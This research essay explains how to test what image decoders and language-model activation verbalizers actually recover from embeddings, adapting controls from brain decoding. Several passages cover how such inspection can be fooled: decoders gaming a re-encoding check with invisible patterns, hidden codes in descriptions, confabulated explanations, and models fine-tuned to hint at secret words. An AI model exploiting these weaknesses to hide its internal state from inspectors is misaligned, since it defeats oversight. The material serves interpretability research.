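Embeddings computed directly from a picture lack the noise found in those predicted from brain activity. The effect of that noise depends partly on whether the errors in different features are related. In *Readout Representation* (2025), Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, from the Kyoto and ATR group, added random noise to VGG19's features until they correlated with the true ones at only 0.3. A pixel search with a weak prior still recovered the pictures from the lower and middle layers, with a correlation above 0.9. Takagi and Nishimoto's translator predicted its caption features with a correlation of about 0.3 too, yet much of the picture was missing. The two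 feature correlations are not strictly comparable, since the VGG19 one is calculated across the features of a picture and the translator's across pictures. Random noise differs from feature to feature, so it largely cancels out when many features describe the same edge. A ridge translator's errors don't cancel in this way because all its predictions use the same weights on the training pictures, which makes the errors related.

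The shortage of **training pairs** also mostly disappears. ImageNet has about six photographs for every pixel value in a 256×256 colour picture, so even a linear decoder would probably avoid the hard limit that output dimension collapse places on brain translators. Pairs are still scarce for unusual pictures, as with the Cityscapes masks, but researchers can make more by running more pictures through the encoder.

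What researchers can test depends heavily on their access to the network or brain. Bordes and colleagues could put thousands of generated pictures back through the encoder, but doing the same with a brain would mean showing every picture to the person in the scanner. Searches like Mahendran and Vedaldi's also require knowing how each feature changes with each pixel. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that this rules out applying them directly to recordings from a real brain.

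Because the true embedding is known, errors can't come from predicting it, a step that systems decoding brain activity still need. *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026), for instance, uses a new model of brain activity but, like MindEye2, trains its reconstruction stage to predict CLIP and autoencoder features. Such targets can themselves be poor. For some of its datasets, *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* computes the text target from the name of the object's category, so even a perfect prediction of that target would convey only the category.

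Shared data can be a bigger problem for networks than for brains. In RCDM's main experiments, the encoder and decoder were both trained on ImageNet, and the test photographs came from it too. If nearly all ImageNet photographs of some fish show a person holding it, the decoder can add the hands even if the encoder discarded them. Bordes and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the comparison of backbone and projector on other kinds of pictures, so that finding does not depend on regularities specific to ImageNet, although individual details in a reconstruction still might.

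Of the causes that critics identify in brain decoding, noise and scarce paired data therefore matter little here. Clustered pictures are a problem only if researchers choose to test on them, since new kinds of picture are easy to try. The latent features are still lossy by design, because the experiment is meant to reveal the loss. The prior is just as strong, and it can hide that loss. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) demonstrates this in a system that sharpens low-resolution pictures. When the researchers replaced the features from the encoder's eight shallowest layers with their training-set averages, agreement with the input fell sharply, but the scores for how good the pictures looked fell only slightly.

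## Apply the brain-decoding controls to an artificial embedding

When researchers decode a picture from a network's embedding, they need to determine which details came from the embedding and which the decoder added, just as they do with a brain scan. The controls from brain decoding also apply here, with small changes. Most are easier to run, because researchers can compute the embedding of any picture.

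| Control | How to run it on an embedding | What it shows | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split audit | Compare the test pictures with the training pictures of both encoder and decoder | Whether the decoder could be recalling familiar pictures | Easier, unless developers keep their training data private |
| Withheld categories | Retrain the decoder without one category, then decode embeddings from it | Whether the decoder can draw content it never learned | Easier, but each category needs a new decoder |
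| Recovery check | Train the same decoder on embeddings that certainly contain, or certainly lack, a detail | Whether the decoder shows the detail when it is there and invents it when it isn't | Easier |
| Null embeddings | Decode a random vector, another picture's embedding or a category average | How much of the picture appears without the right embedding | Easier |
| Bottleneck | Squeeze the embedding into a few low-precision numbers and retrain the decoder | How much information the picture needs | Easy to run, harder to interpret |
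| Same-category identification | Use the decoded picture to pick the original out of many photographs of the same kind | Whether the picture preserves what distinguishes them | Easier |

Researchers withhold a category only from the decoder's training data, because the encoder is what they are studying. If a decoder that never trained on skiing still draws a skier from a skiing photograph's embedding, recall from training can't explain the result. A failure is less informative because the decoder may miss information that the embedding contains, as Bordes and colleagues' first decoder did with street-scene masks.

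The recovery check needs the most adapting because in brain decoding it replaces predicted features with true ones, and a network's embedding is already the true one. Researchers can instead use embeddings whose contents they control. To test for colour, they could compute every embedding from a greyscale copy and train the decoder to produce the colour original. Any correct colour would then be a guess from shapes and textures, like the green lawns that Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded from greyscale descriptors. To test whether the decoder uses colour information when it is present, they could append the photograph's average colour to the embedding. If the decoder doesn't use this added colour, wrong colours in its normal output don't show that the embedding lacks colour.

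A bottleneck is harder to interpret in an embedding than in brain data because an embedding has no noise to limit how much information each number can carry. A single 32-bit number can distinguish 2³², or about 4.3 billion, pictures, so researchers should limit the precision of the numbers as well as how many there are. If each of 20 numbers is rounded to one of four levels, together they can carry at most 40 bits. Researchers can then plot picture quality against bits, alongside the baseline and ceiling that Mayo and colleagues recommend for brain decoding.

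Researchers may try several decoders, settings and random seeds and keep the best result, so every control should also include the step of choosing which pictures to show. In an example from Kamitani and Shirakawa, a convincing output has a likelihood ratio of 45 if it is the only one tried, but about 2.7 if it is the best of 20.

### Null embeddings

A random vector is the crudest null embedding. As with random scans, the output may be nonsense only because the input is unlike the generator's training inputs. Giving the vector's values the same averages and correlations as those of real embeddings reduces this problem.

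Swapping in another photograph's embedding gives the decoder normal input. If researchers also use the same starting noise for both runs, any difference between the two pictures must come from the embeddings. As with scans, swapping within a category is the stricter test.

The category average is the mean embedding of many photographs in one category, excluding the test photograph. It keeps what they share and removes most of what distinguishes them. But the average can be an unusual embedding. If every embedding has a shared part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it, each has length √5 ≈ 2.24, while the average of many has length close to 2. Rescaling corrects the length but doesn't restore the individual part, so the decoder may still handle the average badly. A safer baseline is a second decoder trained to reconstruct each photograph from its category's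 average.

The following example uses invented numbers. Researchers decode 500 photographs of everyday objects and check whether each object has the right colour. It does in 92% of the pictures decoded from the true embeddings, which sounds like strong evidence that the embedding records colour. But the colour is also right in 88% of the pictures decoded from category averages, because most bananas are yellow and most fire engines are red. The average leaves 12 points to gain, and the true embedding gains 4 of them:

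(92 − 88) / (100 − 88) = 1/3

The neural dependence score would divide the same 4 points by the real score minus the chance score. If guessing is right 10% of the time, that gives 4/82, or about 0.05. The photograph's own embedding therefore removes one third of the remaining errors, while about 5% of the above-chance score depends on having that embedding.

A net gain of 4 points can also come from different sets of correct answers. Suppose 440 of the 500 objects have the usual colour for their category and 60 do not, and the average gets exactly the usual ones right. The true embedding gets 460 right, which could be all 440 usual objects and 20 unusual ones, or 400 usual objects and all 60 unusual ones. In the second case, the ratio greatly understates how well the embedding records colour, and something else is causing errors on the usual objects. Reporting results for the unusual objects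 separately would distinguish the two cases.

If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.9 points with 500 photographs and about 4.2 points with 100. With 100 photographs, a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

### Editing one thing at a time

With a network, researchers can change one detail of a photograph, compute the new embedding and decode it. The decoder and its prior stay the same, so if the starting noise is also fixed, any change in the picture must come from the embedding. The greyscale and zoomed photographs in the RCDM experiments were tests of this kind. The most informative edits produce images that the prior makes unlikely. For example, a decoder is unlikely to draw a blue banana unless the embedding contains information about the colour.

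An edit can change more than the researcher intends. A greyscale photograph may look old, and the encoder may record "old photograph" rather than the absence of colour. The decoder would then draw a grey picture because old photographs are usually grey. Recolouring a single object makes this explanation less likely. If the decoded picture doesn't show the edit, the embedding may lack that detail, or the decoder may never have learned to draw objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana.

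Bordes and colleagues also edited an embedding. They started with a photograph of a dog in clothes and looked at a group of photographs with similar embeddings, in which only one dog wore clothes. They found the numbers that were most often non-zero in this group and set them to zero in the original embedding. The decoder then drew clothes without a dog. When they instead replaced those numbers with the values from a photograph of an unclothed dog, the decoder drew that dog wearing clothes. This suggests that the embedding stores the dog and its clothing partly in separate numbers. However, the evidence is a few sample pictures, and the edited embeddings were unlike those the decoder trained on.

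### Decoding an untrained network

Decoding an untrained network of the same design as the encoder tests whether a good reconstruction is evidence that the encoder learned to represent what the picture shows. He, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, reconstructed photographs from networks with random weights and got better results than from trained networks of the same design. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports the same result with a trained decoder, which also learned faster when the encoder was random.

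A random network can preserve a picture because mixing numbers together need not destroy information. Multiply a list x of n numbers by a random n × n matrix W, and the result looks like noise. But W almost certainly has an inverse, so

W⁻¹(Wx) = x

Real networks also include steps that do lose information, but much of the picture can survive without any training.

Comparing the results from the trained and untrained networks therefore tells us more than either result alone. If a dog's position is reconstructed equally well from both, the network's design is enough to explain why that information survived. If the dog's breed is reconstructed only from the trained network, training made the breed easier to decode. If a detail is reconstructed less well after training, the network may have discarded it or stored it in a form that is harder to turn into a picture. *Randomness in Deconvolutional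 Networks for Visual Representation* mentions both possibilities.

No brain study can include this control, because nobody can scan an adult's brain as it would be without experience. Few studies of diffusion decoders report scores for it. Bordes and colleagues decoded an untrained network alongside trained ones, but published only sample pictures.

### Passing the picture back through the encoder

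Re-encoding means running the decoded picture through the encoder and comparing the new embedding with the original one. A mismatch shows that the decoder failed to match its input, but a match is weaker evidence than it seems because very different pictures can share an embedding.

A 256×256 colour picture has 196,608 values, and the embeddings in most RCDM experiments have 2,048. Matching an embedding therefore puts at most 2,048 conditions on the picture, which typically leaves at least 194,560 independent ways to change it slightly without changing the embedding. If the encoder ignores colour, pictures of a brown dog and a black dog can both match the embedding. The check shows that the decoded picture is one possible source of the embedding, but not that its details are right.

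Training can weaken the check further. Suppose researchers train a decoder G to minimise

‖E(G(h)) − h‖²

where h is the embedding and E the encoder. This directly rewards a match after re-encoding, and the decoder could achieve one by adding faint patterns that shift the embedding without visibly changing the picture.

Bordes and colleagues produced such a pattern by altering a photograph of a dog with a fast gradient sign attack, which moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The altered photograph still looked like a dog, but its embedding from a network trained with labels decoded to an image of a lion. With networks trained without labels, the decoded images still showed dogs until the alteration was visible to the eye. If a nearly unchanged photograph of a dog can have a lion's embedding, a decoder could in principle learn to draw a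 dog that re-encodes as a lion.

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue more generally that once a generator is trained against a learned judge that scores only its output, those scores lose their value as evidence, because the generator has been trained to pass. RCDM's re-encoding results avoid this problem because its training never uses the encoder's response to a generated picture. The problem does affect methods that search for a picture with matching features, since they select pictures for the same match that re-encoding measures.

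Researchers can make re-encoding harder to cheat by slightly blurring, cropping or compressing the reconstructed picture first. They can also compare it with the original picture using an encoder that wasn't used in training. Neither step helps with details that the original encoder ignores, so researchers also need single-factor edits.

### What a normal-looking picture is worth

A normal-looking decoded picture is weak evidence that an AI system's internal state is normal, because a decoder trained on ordinary photographs tends to produce ordinary photographs even from unusual embeddings. An inspector would have noticed the attack only by comparing the decoded lion with the photograph of the dog. If 99% of normal states and 90% of abnormal ones produced normal-looking pictures (these numbers are again invented), the likelihood ratio would be only 1.1. Estimating the 90% requires deliberately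 creating abnormal states, for example by attacking the input or damaging the network, and counting how often the pictures look normal.

### The same question for language models

The closest tests of this worry involve text. Some methods pass a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, to a second language model that describes them in words. The second model acts as the decoder, and its general knowledge acts as the prior.

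Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the descriptions contain more than the describing model could produce from the prompt alone. They used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A describing model trained for the task answered from another model's activations, while an ordinary model answered from the prompt text alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, both were right 64% of the time on average. With Ministral 8B, the model given only the prompt was right 68% of the time, compared with 61% for the model given activations.

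They also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstructed text. This method also averaged 64%, so the describing model could have done as well by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

To rule out that shortcut, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, which the describing model had not learned. When each person's attributes fitted the associations of their name, the trained describing model got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and attributes were all made up, accuracy was 0% on every question.

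They then reversed the setup, giving the made-up facts to the describing model but not to the target model. A faithful description would contain none of those facts, yet the trained describing model answered with them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. The target's activations can't have supplied these answers, though guessing from a short list of possible answers may account for some of them.

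In response, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describing models on about a million examples from more varied tasks in *Activation Oracles*. They rebuilt the shuffled test with 100 invented people because the original data were not public. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The prompts contained only a name, and the describing models had trained only on activations from before the fine-tuning, so the improvement is evidence that they extracted something the target model had learned.

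An accuracy of 14% is low, given that the target models could recall more than 80% of the facts when asked openly, but the activations may not contain the facts in an accessible form. Karvonen and colleagues note that in a related dataset, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations reached only 25%. They also tested 20 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their describing model named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. They warn that the describing model often guesses wrongly without indicating uncertainty.

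*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a clean control. The same text went through three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word. An unchanged describing model gave a different answer for each copy. The prompt was identical, so recovering it can't explain the differences.

#### Descriptions trained by re-encoding

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made re-encoding the training goal. One model describes an activation, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. This goal does not require the description to be true. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, but the descriptions made false claims about the prompt at a substantial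 rate throughout training. Deleting true claims hurt the rebuilding more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was not reliable enough to check individual claims.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained hidden codes, the text equivalent of faint patterns in a picture. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

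Editing the descriptions gave evidence that some of their content affects the target model's behavior. In one test, the prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit didn't name odd numbers as the answer, so it probably altered how the model represented the reward.

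*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the usefulness and truth of such descriptions separately. In four released systems, the prompt contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. Yet a separate model given only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A claim that the prompt doesn't support can still be true of the model, which may represent things the prompt never mentions, but many of these claims were invented names and quotations.

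They also ran a text version of same-category identification. They paired each description with that of a closely related text that had a different answer, such as one in which the lender and borrower of a book had swapped places, and compared how probable the correct answer was given each description. Early in training, the correct answer was about 2 to 3 times as probable given the right description as given the wrong one. After a few hundred updates, this rose to about 3 to 11 times. Over training as a whole, re-encoding improved and the descriptions carried more specific information, but they also became less trustworthy, with more unsupported claims and writing defects.

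Lek and colleagues show that the training goal can also miss useful information. If activations have length 1, the smallest average squared error that any single guess of length 1 can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, just as all four directions do. The error stays at 2, so training gives the description no credit. Their alternative rewards descriptions that help a diffusion model remove noise from the activation, which does depend on ruling out up and down. In three models, it kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.
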